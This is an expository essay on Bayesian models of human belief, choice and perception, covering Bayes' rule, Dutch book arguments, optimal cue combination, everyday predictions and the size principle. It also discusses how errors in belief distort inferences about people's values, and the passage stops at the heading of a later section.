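# Are people approximately Bayesian? Models of human inference and choice, and what they imply for inferring values from behaviour

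## What it means to call a person Bayesian

A Bayesian model describes a person as someone who holds beliefs with varying degrees of confidence, revises that confidence by a fixed rule when evidence arrives, and then takes whichever action looks best given those beliefs and the person's wishes. The name comes from Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. The theory began as an account of how a rational agent ought to reason, and since the 1950s psychologists have also used it to try to describe how people actually reason. Researchers still disagree about how well it does this, partly because they do not always mean the same thing by "Bayesian".

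### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes something. The entry on Bayesianism in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Mary thinks the coin is fair, so her credence in heads is 0.5. Her credence can differ from the actual chance without contradiction because it measures how strongly she believes the coin will land heads, not how often it does.

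Bayesians require a person's degrees of belief to be coherent, meaning that together they follow the rules of probability. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.2 must give a dry day 0.8. If two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must be the sum of their separate probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out that, outside games of chance, probability theory only constrains how probabilities relate to each other and does not determine their values. For example, someone who is 90% sure that it will snow in Cairo in July, and 10% sure that it won't, is coherent.

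Bayes' rule governs the change from one set of degrees to the next. Take a person who lives where it rains on one day in five. Before looking out of the window, this person gives rain a probability of 0.2, which is the prior. Then come dark clouds, which appear on 90% of rainy mornings and on 30% of dry ones. The clouds are three times as probable if the day will be wet as if it will be dry, and this factor of three is the likelihood ratio. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite:

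posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of rain are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. This is the posterior, the degree of belief in rain after seeing the dark clouds. Counting mornings gives the same answer. Of 100 mornings, 20 are wet, and 18 of those have dark clouds. The other 80 are dry, and 24 of those have dark clouds. So it rains on 18 of the 42 mornings with dark clouds.

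Dark clouds are a good sign of rain, but a dry day is still more likely because dry days are much more common. In *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, Griffiths (2024) adds a third hypothesis to a similar example, that a forest fire has turned the sky grey. Fire would explain the grey sky about as well as rain does, but fires are rare. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, so a very small prior can make a hypothesis unlikely even when it fits the evidence well.

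Bayes' rule does not determine the prior. A visitor from the desert who starts with a 2% expectation of rain and sees the same clouds should end at about 6%, and has followed the rule as well as the local who ends at 43%. Philosophers disagree about whether a prior must satisfy any requirement beyond coherence. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want belief spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. Experimenters often avoid the question by telling participants the prior and the likelihoods. The rule then gives a single answer, the Bayesian benchmark, which experimenters can compare with participants' answers.

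### From belief to choice

Beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. The other ingredient is utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome. It need not track happiness, since someone may want the fairer result and be less happy for getting it. Bayesian decision theory has the person choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a picnic:

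expected utility = P(rain) × U(wet picnic) + P(dry) × U(dry picnic)

Suppose a dry picnic is worth 10 to someone, a wet one −20, and staying at home 0. With a prior probability of rain of 0.2, the picnic has an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4, so the person should go. Once they have seen the clouds, its expected utility falls to 5.7 − 8.6, or about −2.9, so they should stay at home. A friend with the same beliefs, for whom a wet picnic is worth only −5, has an expected utility of 3.6 and should go. Another friend dislikes a wet picnic as much as the first person does, but comes from the desert and thinks rain unlikely, and should also go. An onlooker who only sees one of these friends leave for a picnic under a dark sky cannot tell whether that friend minds rain less or thinks it less likely.

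### Three separate claims

Calling a person Bayesian can mean one of three things. The first is a norm that people ought to hold coherent beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility. The second is that people's answers match those the rule gives. The third is that some mental process stores a prior, works out how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and multiplies the two.

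One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A farmer who has watched the sky for forty years may see dark clouds, call the chance of rain "a bit under evens", and match the answer Bayes' rule gives without multiplying anything. A student may multiply correctly but start from a misremembered prior and get an answer far from the benchmark. Neither example bears on the norm, whose merits don't depend on how well people follow it.

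### Why the rule serves as a standard

The best-known defence of the norm is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent believes a proposition to degree 0.75 and its negation to degree 0.30, which add up to more than 1. If degrees of belief set the prices the agent will accept, the agent will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The agent has then paid $105 and will collect exactly $100. Violating any of the probability rules exposes a bettor to a Dutch book, and a similar argument applies to people who don't update by Bayes' rule.

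Critics question the link between believing and betting. A person who dislikes gambling may turn down a bet they consider excellent, and so never lose money. Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, reply that abstaining does not help, because the incoherent person still regards each bet as fair, and so as leaving some chance of a win, and this opinion is bound to be false of the whole set. Other critics object that the prospect of losing money is a practical reason, when the question was about good belief. The argument from accuracy addresses this objection by measuring how far a set of credences lies from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. For every incoherent set, there is a coherent one that lies closer to the truth however things turn out. With squared distances, the agent above would be more accurate with credences of 0.725 and 0.275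 than with 0.75 and 0.30, whether the proposition is true or false.

The updating rule changes beliefs only when new evidence arrives, so it does not obviously account for someone who becomes more confident in a theory by working out its consequences. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity entailed the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and his confidence in the theory rose although he had made no new observation. An ideal Bayesian would have seen all the theory's consequences at once, because coherence, taken strictly, requires certainty about every logical truth. No human has that certainty, but defenders answer that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it.

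Expected utility has faced a more direct challenge. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of lotteries, of which Chater and Oaksford give one version. The first choice is between two lotteries of 100 tickets, one with ten tickets for $1 million and the other with one ticket for $5 million and eight for $1 million. Most people choose the second. The other choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with one ticket for $5 million, 98 for $1 million and one for nothing. Most people choose the certain million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference implies that $5 million has more than twice the utility of $1 million and the second implies that it has less than twice, so no assignment of utilities fits both. Allais concluded that the theory was wrong. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued similarly that a formal theory of reasoning is acceptable only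 so far as it agrees with untutored intuition. Chater and Oaksford object that being rational then becomes like being in tune with the other musicians, and it is no longer clear how everybody could be wrong.

The Dutch book argument gives a person a reason to have coherent beliefs, but no reason to hold any particular prior. A person's answer therefore counts as a mistake only relative to a prior and likelihoods that the person had reason to accept.

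### Why many modellers claim only a match

Many researchers who build Bayesian models of the mind do not claim that people carry out Bayesian calculations. They draw largely on the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which any information-processing device must be understood, and explained them using a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds, because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level concerns how the device computes, for instance by using Arabic numerals, adding the units first and carrying. The hardware level concerns what physically runs the procedure,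 which could be transistors or a child doing sums. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so one can know what the register computes without knowing how.

Most Bayesian models are at the computational level, meaning that they specify a problem people face and the best solution to it. Marr thought that studying perception only through neurons was like studying bird flight only through feathers, without aerodynamics. Chater and Oaksford add that birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Similarly, people could behave as a Bayesian model predicts without knowing any probability theory.

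The psychologist John Anderson made this into a method, which he called rational analysis, and in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) he applied it to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. The researcher specifies the goals of the cognitive system, models its environment, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour, compares it with the data, then refines the model and repeats the process. Anderson (1991) stressed in *Is human cognition adaptive?* that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment rather than from assumptions about the mind's machinery. For example, a memory should be easier to retrieve the more likely it is to be needed. The entry on rational analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one check, which treated each word in a *New York Times* headline as a demand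 on the reader's memory. The pattern of those demands resembled the one Anderson's model had assumed, and it predicted the main qualitative effects in human recall.

Rational analysis can also overturn a judgement that people are irrational, as it did with Peter Wason's selection task. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. In the classic results, 4% of people chose those two cards and 46% chose the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater proposed in 1994 that people treat the task as an inquiry under uncertainty and choose the cards from which they expect to learn most. If the things a rule mentions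 are rare, as ravens and black things are in the rule that all ravens are black, checking whether a black thing is a raven is more informative than checking one of the countless things that are not black. Assuming such rarity, ranking the four cards by expected information gives the same order as ranking them by how often people choose them. A critic might object that, with enough ingenuity, any behaviour can be shown to be optimal for some problem. Chater and Oaksford accept this danger and answer that such an explanation must be simple and independently plausible, like any other in science.

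In 2012, researchers disagreed over how much Bayesian modellers were claiming. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, wrote that a match between behaviour and the optimal solution does not imply that people compute that solution. People could not do so in realistic tasks, since exact inference is already intractable for the roughly 1,000 kinds of smell receptor in the nose. A process that approximates the right answer need not look Bayesian either. Someone who stores past examples and recalls those most similar to the present case can come close to the posterior, with the stored examples serving as the prior and similarity as the likelihood. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, doubted that this modest position was the usual one. They pointed to article titles that announce optimal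 performance and to passages about Bayesian computation in the brain, and they asked what a description of the ideal answer adds if the mechanism is something else. The critics have a good case about what the literature had been saying, but agreement with the rule is still weak evidence about procedure, since many procedures would produce it.

### What "approximately" could mean

Psychologists' views on whether people are Bayesian have changed with the tasks they chose to study. Ward Edwards and his colleagues, who brought Bayes' rule into the laboratory around 1960, found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but too little. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, reported systematic errors, which they traced to judging probability by resemblance, and for about fifteen years many psychologists considered the Bayesian description refuted. Roger Shepard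 revived it in 1987 with a probabilistic account of how people and animals generalise from one object to another, and Anderson's book followed. After 2000, new methods from statistics and machine learning let researchers build Bayesian models of word learning, movement, causal reasoning and how people infer one another's goals. Griffiths observes that these models mostly concern tasks other than the explicit probability judgements that Kahneman and Tversky studied. Some model only a part of the person, such as the visual system, which might follow Bayes' rule even if the person as a whole does not.

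Because the results are so mixed, whether people are approximately Bayesian depends largely on what "approximately" means, and the word has at least three readings. The most demanding is that people's answers lie close to the benchmark. In the clouds example, they would say something like 40% or 45%, and a large, systematic gap would refute the claim.

On a weaker reading, a person is Bayesian if their answers move in the right direction, even if by the wrong amount. Someone who goes from 20% to 30% on seeing the clouds passes, and so does someone who jumps to 75%, the answer one gets by forgetting that dry days are more common. Almost anyone who takes clouds as a sign of rain passes this test, so it is informative only when the size of the error follows a pattern.

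The remaining reading is that people follow a procedure that would reach the benchmark if they had more time, memory or computation. For example, a person might recall five cloudy mornings at random and report the share that turned wet. The answer might be 20%, 40% or 60%. With 500 mornings, it would be close to 43%. This reading allows for large errors but predicts that they shrink as the person does more of the same work, so an error that persists despite that work counts against it.

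The choice between these readings affects what we infer about people's values from their behaviour. If the clouds raise the belief in rain only to 30% for the person who values a wet picnic at −20, the picnic has an expected utility of 7 − 6 = 1, and the person goes. An onlooker who knows what a dry picnic is worth to this person, but assumes a full Bayesian update to 43%, would conclude from the outing that a wet picnic is no worse than about −13. The onlooker would then underestimate how much the person dislikes a wet picnic, because the person's belief changed less than the onlooker assumed.

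## Combining uncertain signals in perception and movement

People come closest to the Bayesian benchmark when they judge the size or position of something by eye, ear or hand. None of these senses is exact, so someone who judges the thickness of the same book many times by sight will give slightly different answers. The standard deviation of those answers, or its square, the variance, measures how imprecise a single look is. A second sense is useful, according to Ernst (2006), because it can stand in when the first fails and because the two together can give a more reliable estimate than either alone.

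### The rule for combining two estimates

Suppose sight gives an estimate x₁ with variance σ₁² and touch gives an estimate x₂ with variance σ₂². Neither tends to err in one direction, and their errors are independent. If sight gets a weight of w and touch the remaining 1 − w, the combined estimate is w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, and its variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², so the variance is smallest when

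w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each estimate therefore gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. With standard deviations of 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch, the variances are 1 and 4, their inverses are 1 and 0.25, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the book looks 50 mm thick and feels 55 mm thick, the best estimate is 51 mm. Its variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.89 mm, slightly better than the 1 mm for sight alone. A plain average of the two would have a standard deviation of about 1.12 mm, so a person who gave both senses equal weight would do worse than one who ignored touch.

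Bayes' rule gives the same result if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and the person has no prior reason to favour any thickness. The posterior is then proportional to the product of the two likelihoods. That product is another bell curve, centred on the weighted average, and its inverse variance is the sum of the other two (1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which gives a variance of 0.8). Someone who also knows how thick such books usually are, and how much they vary, can treat that knowledge as one more estimate and weight it by its own inverse variance.

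### Height by sight and touch

Psychologists had long known that vision often overrides touch. People who grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that makes it appear rectangular perceive roughly the shape they see. *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) proposed that vision dominates only when it is the more precise sense, and tested this by making vision less precise.

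Ernst and Banks had four people judge which of two ridges, each about 55 mm high and presented in turn for one second, was taller. Participants saw the ridges as patterns of dots in a three-dimensional display, and felt them between finger and thumb through devices that pushed back as a solid object would. The experimenters first measured each sense alone, taking as the threshold the difference in height that people judged correctly 84% of the time. For touch, it was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight, it was 4% with a clear display and rose to 20% as the experimenters scattered the dots in depth. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so under the rule sight should have a weight of about 0.82 with the clear display and about 0.15 with the noisiest one.

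Participants then saw and felt each ridge at the same time, and in one ridge of each pair the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. Suppose a ridge that looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high seems as tall as an ordinary 57 mm ridge. The judgement is then five sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so sight has a weight of about 0.83. Ernst and Banks found that the weight of sight fell as the display became noisier, much as predicted, and that the thresholds with both senses together were also close to the predictions. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so participants must have adjusted the weights during the one second they saw the ridge. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed the conflicts.

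The experiment had only four participants, but it was a strict test because the single-sense trials fixed the predictions and left nothing to adjust afterwards. Ernst and Banks suggested that neurons tuned to different heights could combine sight and touch without separately calculating variances or weights. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity among the visual neurons, and a noisy view produces a broad one. Multiplying this pattern by the corresponding pattern for touch gives a peak nearer to the sharper of the two.

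### Learning a prior by reaching

The ridge experiment involved no significant prior. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) gave people a prior to learn. Ten participants reached 20 cm to a target with a hand they could not see. A cursor represented the fingertip, but the computer shifted it sideways by a different amount on each reach, on average 1 cm to the right with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor flashed for a tenth of a second as a sharp dot, a moderately scattered cloud of dots or a widely scattered one, or did not appear at all. Participants saw where the cursor ended up only on the sharp-dot trials. After 1,000 practice reaches, they pointed an average of 0.97 cm to the left of the target on trials without a flash, almost exactly cancelling the average shift.

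On the other trials, participants could have used one of three strategies. Someone who relied only on the flash would correct for the whole shift they saw, however blurred it was. Someone who had learned a fixed response from the sharp trials would apply it at every level of blur. A Bayesian would rely more on the average shift of 1 cm as the flash became less informative, and this is what the participants did. From the participants' errors, Körding and Wolpert estimated the standard deviation of their visual uncertainty at 0.36, 0.67 and 0.8 cm for the three kinds of flash. With these values, the weighting rule gives the prior weights of 0.34, 0.64 and 0.72. For a true shift of 2 cm, the average correction would be about 1.7 cm after a sharp flash and 1.3 cm after the most blurred one.

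Six other people faced a harder prior, with shifts clustered around two values 4 cm apart. After 4,000 reaches, their corrections followed the curved pattern expected with such a prior, and the best-fitting model put the two clusters 4.8 cm apart.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ridges in one respect, because Körding and Wolpert inferred the visual uncertainty from the same reaches that the model was meant to explain, whereas Ernst and Banks measured it separately. So Körding and Wolpert claimed only a qualitative match. Their results do rule out both of the simpler strategies, since neither predicts that blur will change the average correction in this way.

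### One source or two

Averaging two signals makes sense only if they come from the same thing. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the audience sees the puppet's mouth move and locates things more precisely by eye than by ear. If the puppet were at the other end of the stage, the illusion would fail. The brain therefore has to judge first whether the sight and the sound share a cause, and Bayes' rule applies to this judgment as well.

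Suppose a person locates a flash with a standard deviation of 1 degree and a sound with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If both come from one place, the gap between the two readings has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so gaps of more than a few degrees are rare. If the flash and sound are unrelated, the gap might have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If the person starts with even odds, a gap of 2 degrees raises the probability of a common source to about 86%. A gap of 5 degrees lowers it to about 43%, and a gap of 10 degrees to less than 0.1%.

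The person can then average two estimates of the sound's location, one from both senses and one from hearing alone, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one to use. The flash pulls this average by about 1.4 degrees when the flash and sound are 2 degrees apart, by 1.7 degrees when they are 5 degrees apart, and hardly at all when they are 10 degrees apart. A fixed weight of 0.8 on vision would predict a pull of 8 degrees at the largest separation.

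People tend to discount one of two signals when the two disagree widely. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, call this well established and mention Körding and colleagues' (2007) explanation that people infer that the signals come from separate sources. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) also point out that the nearly optimal results for sight and touch came from stimuli in the same location.

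People may also differ in how readily they assume a common source. Matthew O'Donohue of Queensland University of Technology and colleagues compared 35 musicians with 35 nonmusicians in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Human Perception and Performance*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Musicians are less prone to the ventriloquism illusion, study finds* that a flash pulled the musicians' judgements of where a sound came from less than it pulled the nonmusicians'. More precise senses could explain this, and so could a lower prior probability that a flash and a sound belong together. In the example above, lowering the prior odds from 1:1 to 1:2 reduces the pull at 5 degrees from 1.7 to 1.1, but sharper hearing would reduce it too. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the prior was responsible, and Dolan presents this as a possible explanation. The comparison cannot show that musical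 training changed anyone's prior, since people who already keep sights and sounds apart may be more likely to take up an instrument.

### Where perception misses the benchmark

Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight kinds of perceptual task and found departures from the benchmark in all of them. Even when combining signals, people in one study located things as though sight were more reliable than it was, and people in several other studies did no better with two signals than with one. Children do not combine their senses optimally until they are about ten. The review also lists the cursor experiment as a departure, because participants treated the blurred feedback as less uncertain than it was.

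Other tasks show similar errors. When one stimulus is more common than another, or brings a larger reward, people usually shift their answers in the right direction but not far enough. Averages across a group can also hide individual bias. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who each completed four sessions judging which way a pattern tilted, and found a significant bias towards one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. The size-weight illusion is even harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although people expect smaller things to be lighter and a prior should pull their judgement towards that expectation.

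Such errors could come from using the wrong strategy or from using the right one imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* notes that several earlier reports of suboptimal performance could not distinguish between these two causes.

Rahnev and Denison argued that calling behaviour "optimal" or "suboptimal" means little without a model that specifies the likelihood, the prior, the penalty for each kind of error and the rule for choosing an answer. For any likelihood, set of penalties and decision rule, some prior makes that rule the best one, which supports the worry that any behaviour can be shown to be optimal for some problem. Rahnev and Denison therefore want researchers to test each component separately. For instance, faint moving patterns look slower than they are, and some modellers attributed this to a prior that most things move slowly. Later experiments found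 that faint patterns can look faster than they are when they move quickly, which such a prior does not predict.

The journal published 27 commentaries with the review. Claire Chambers and Konrad Kording, who co-ran the cursor experiment, searched for papers from 1995 to 2018 on optimality in human behaviour. About 30% claimed optimal or nearly optimal performance and 25% claimed suboptimal performance, so they doubted that the field was as preoccupied with optimality as the review suggested. They also defended Bayesian models as a benchmark, whether or not people perform optimally. Rahnev and Denison replied that, in the most cited journals of that sample, four papers claimed optimality and none claimed suboptimality. Romain Brette objected to the framework itself. He argued that estimating the height of a ridge is easy once one knows that there is a ridge, and that the harder part of perception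 is working out what objects a scene contains.

The complaint about adjustable models is much weaker for the ridge experiment, because separate trials determined the weights. But people in that experiment judged a simple quantity from two signals that nearly agreed, so the result doesn't support a general claim that perception is optimal.

A more recent dispute concerns how much information people retain when they decide. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, concluded from four experiments that most sensory information is lost before the decision. In one version of their task, people briefly see circles in four colours and pick the most common colour from two or four options. Suppose white is the most common, but someone thinks green is, and then has to choose between white and red. They could still choose white if they remembered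 how common each colour seemed, but they would have to guess if they remembered only that green seemed most common. People's answers were closer to what would be expected if they remembered only the colour that seemed most common.

Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, replied that the task gave people no reason to remember more than the most common colour, because it was always among the options. Ignoring the other colours could then be resource-rational, meaning it makes the best use of limited attention and memory. They added trials that left out the most common colour, and over three experiments made it harder to succeed without information about all four colours. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the model that keeps only one colour fitted best, but not by enough to rule out the other models. A model that keeps two colours fitted best in the second experiment,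 and one that keeps all four fitted best in the third. The simple representation that Yeon and Rahnev found therefore seems to be at least partly a response to the task, and failure on one task is weak evidence of a fixed limit.

### From perception to deliberate judgement

In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) investigated why people do well in many perceptual tasks but badly in many judgements that require thought. Participants saw eight striped patches and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. The experimenters made the task harder either by making the patches faint, so that they were difficult to see, or by keeping them clear but varying their tilts widely, so that they were difficult to average. Each change reduced accuracy by roughly 12%.

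On some trials participants saw a cue that had a 75% probability of indicating the correct answer. They relied on it more when the patches were faint than in the easy condition, as Bayes' rule requires. When the tilts varied, they relied on it less than in the easy condition, although they made as many errors as with faint patches and should have relied on it more. They were also overconfident when the tilts varied. Another group of 18 could decline to answer and receive a "correct" result with 75% probability, and they declined less often when the tilts varied than when the patches were faint. Participants learned after each choice whether it was right, but still did not adjust for their errors when the tilts varied. A Bayesian model that included noise in seeing the patches, but not the noise added by combining them, reproduced this behaviour.

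If the same holds outside the laboratory, people may weigh evidence well when the uncertainty comes from their senses and badly when it comes from their own effort to combine conflicting information. Much deliberate reasoning, such as weighing a product's benefits against its drawbacks, involves the second kind of uncertainty. But the experiment used a visual task, so extending its result to problems in words is a conjecture.

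Chambers and Kording found that people who had learned a prior through movement did not make full use of it in another laboratory task, a perceptual decision that called for the same weighting. Participants in the cursor experiment had 1,000 reaches to learn how large the shifts usually were, whereas someone who reads in a word problem that a disease affects one person in a hundred is given the prior once, as a number.

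## Prior knowledge of everyday quantities, and whether the models can be tested

People have many priors that no experimenter taught them. They know roughly how long people live and how long a cake takes to bake, because they have come across many cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people use such knowledge by asking them to predict a total from a single number. For example, if a film has taken $40 million so far, how much will it take altogether?

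### How the shape of a prior fixes the best guess

The number in the question is t, and the unknown total is T, which must be at least as large as t. The prior is how common totals of each size are. For the likelihood, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that one is equally likely to come across a case at any point between its beginning and its end, so the probability of meeting it at t is proportional to 1/T. For example, a film that makes $50 million in total is twice as likely to have made about $40 million when one hears of it as a film that makes $100 million in total. They took the best guess to be the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to be above or below.

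Excluding infant deaths, life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The posterior median has no simple formula for a bell curve, but calculating it numerically gives a predicted age at death of about 71 for a man of 18, 77 for a man of 61, 91 for a man of 83 and 101 for a man of 96. Knowing that a man is 18 gives almost no information about how long he will live, so the prediction stays near the average, though a little below 75 because the factor 1/T gives more weight to shorter lives. A man of 96 has already outlived nearly everyone, and the prediction is only a few years beyond his current age.

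Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^−γ, where a larger γ means that big totals are rarer. Multiplying by 1/T gives a posterior proportional to T^−(γ+1) for all totals above t, and the probability that the total exceeds some value x is then

P(T > x) = (t/x)^γ

Setting this to one half gives the best guess:

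x = 2^(1/γ) × t

The best guess is therefore always the same multiple of the takings so far. For real films the multiple is about 1.5, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.7. A film that has taken $6 million should take about $9 million in total, and one that has taken $40 million should take about $60 million. The same rule would be absurd for human lifespans, since it would predict that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old will live to 112.

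The reigns of pharaohs and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives instead follow an Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then falls off exponentially. The prior is proportional to T × exp(−T/β). The factor 1/T cancels the T in front, so the best guess becomes t + β ln 2. The number of years to add is therefore the same however long the pharaoh has already ruled.

### How close people came

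Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave the questions to two groups of undergraduates, 208 in one and 142 in the other. Each person answered one question about each of five quantities, with t set to one of five values. The priors came from public records, such as the box office takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems, and the researchers did not adjust them to fit the answers. For life spans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the House, they could not distinguish the median answers from the Bayesian predictions. The answers were also close to the predictions for baking times, whose irregular distribution fits no simple formula. A rule that ignored priors, or used the same prior for everything, could not have produced curves that varied so much between quantities.

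For pharaohs' reigns, people knew the right shape of the distribution but the wrong scale. The true β is about 9.3, so the best guess adds six or seven years to the reign so far, but people's answers were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned. The median answer, 30 years, implies a β of 17.9, which adds about twelve years, and with this mistaken prior the model closely matched the original answers. The students may have started from modern monarchs and not allowed enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

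Two quantities gave no real test of the model. For marriages, 52% of people answered "forever", which made medians useless. For time spent on hold, researchers do not agree on the true distribution, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked for the prior that best fitted the answers. The best fit was a power law with a γ of 2.43, which predicts a total wait about a third longer than the wait so far. Because they chose this prior to fit the answers, the model's agreement with them is much weaker evidence than its agreement with the answers about films.

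### One person's knowledge or a crowd's

Each participant answered only once about each quantity, so the curves appear only in the medians of many people's answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out in 2008 that such medians could look Bayesian even if no individual knew the distribution. In their model, MinK, a person recalls k cases drawn at random from the real distribution, discards any smaller than t and reports the smallest of the rest. Asked about a man of 50, someone who remembers people dying at 40, 80 and 84 answers 80. If every remembered case is too small, the person guesses a fixed percentage above t. With only two remembered cases per person, the model fitted the medians better than the Bayesian model did. Because different people remember different cases, the medians of a large group can reflect the distribution even when each person remembers very little of it.

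Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, found a way to distinguish the two accounts. Each of 35 people answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. After the first question about a quantity, the computer drew t at random between zero and the person's previous answer about that quantity. If someone predicted that a man would live to 80, their next question about lifespans might be about a man of 33.

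The two models predict very different outcomes for such a chain. Suppose a Bayesian answers by drawing a total at random from the posterior. The prior and the likelihood together determine how often each pair of T and t should occur. Repeatedly drawing a new t given T, and then a new T given t, brings the pairs to those proportions and keeps them there. The distribution of answers therefore converges to the person's prior, whatever the first question was. A person who follows MinK will sooner or later report the smallest remembered case. Every later question lies below that case, so the answer never changes again.

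People's answers kept changing, and the starting value stopped affecting them within one to four trials. In the last ten trials, the spread of answers for each quantity often resembled the real distribution. Of the 35 people, 34 tended to predict a higher total for a film when its takings so far were higher, whereas MinK predicts no such relationship for most of them. Across the six quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues could analyse, the average error was 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for MinK with two memories. However, most of this gap comes from film takings, and MinK did slightly better on poems and life spans.

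The result rules out a small, fixed set of memories, but people could still be recalling a few fresh cases each time from a large store, since that can amount to sampling from the posterior. The method also cannot separate a person's prior from the way they turn a posterior into an answer. Someone who always reports the posterior median will give less varied answers than someone with the same prior who draws each answer at random from the posterior. An experimenter who assumes the first person is sampling will therefore infer too narrow a prior.

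### Learning a category from a few examples

The factor 1/T in these predictions is a case of what Joshua Tenenbaum called the size principle. If examples are drawn at random from a category with n members, each has probability 1/n, so the likelihood of k examples is (1/n)^k. Among the categories that contain all the examples, each new example therefore raises the probability of the smaller ones relative to the larger ones.

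Tenenbaum studied this with a number game. People see one or more whole numbers between 1 and 100 that a computer program accepts, and judge which others it would accept. After seeing only 16, people give some credence to other even numbers, other powers of two and numbers close to 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all of them choose powers of two. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they choose numbers around 20.

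Two of the possible categories are the 50 even numbers and the six powers of two from 2 to 64. The number 16 has a probability of 1/50 if the category is even numbers and 1/6 if it is powers of two, a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of powers of two. If a person initially thinks even numbers are ten times as likely to be the program's category, the odds still slightly favour even numbers after one example. After four examples, all powers of two, the likelihood ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, and the odds favour powers of two by about 480 to 1. All four examples are also even, so a learner who only eliminated categories that didn't fit could not rule out even numbers. The size principle accounts for the suspicion that four even numbers chosen at random would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

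The prior is still needed. "Powers of two except 32" also contains all four examples, and because it has only five members, its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". People ignore it because it is a strange category, and the model gives it a very low prior for the same reason. Xu and Tenenbaum applied the approach to word learning in 2007. A child who hears a new word used only for three green peppers has some reason to think it means "green pepper" and not "vegetable". Their model closely matched how adults and children extended new words.

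The principle holds only if the examples are drawn from the category. Suppose instead that somebody who knows nothing about the program types in 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program accepts them all. A program for even numbers and a program for powers of two would both have been certain to accept these numbers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the smaller category has no advantage.

### The charge that modellers choose too freely

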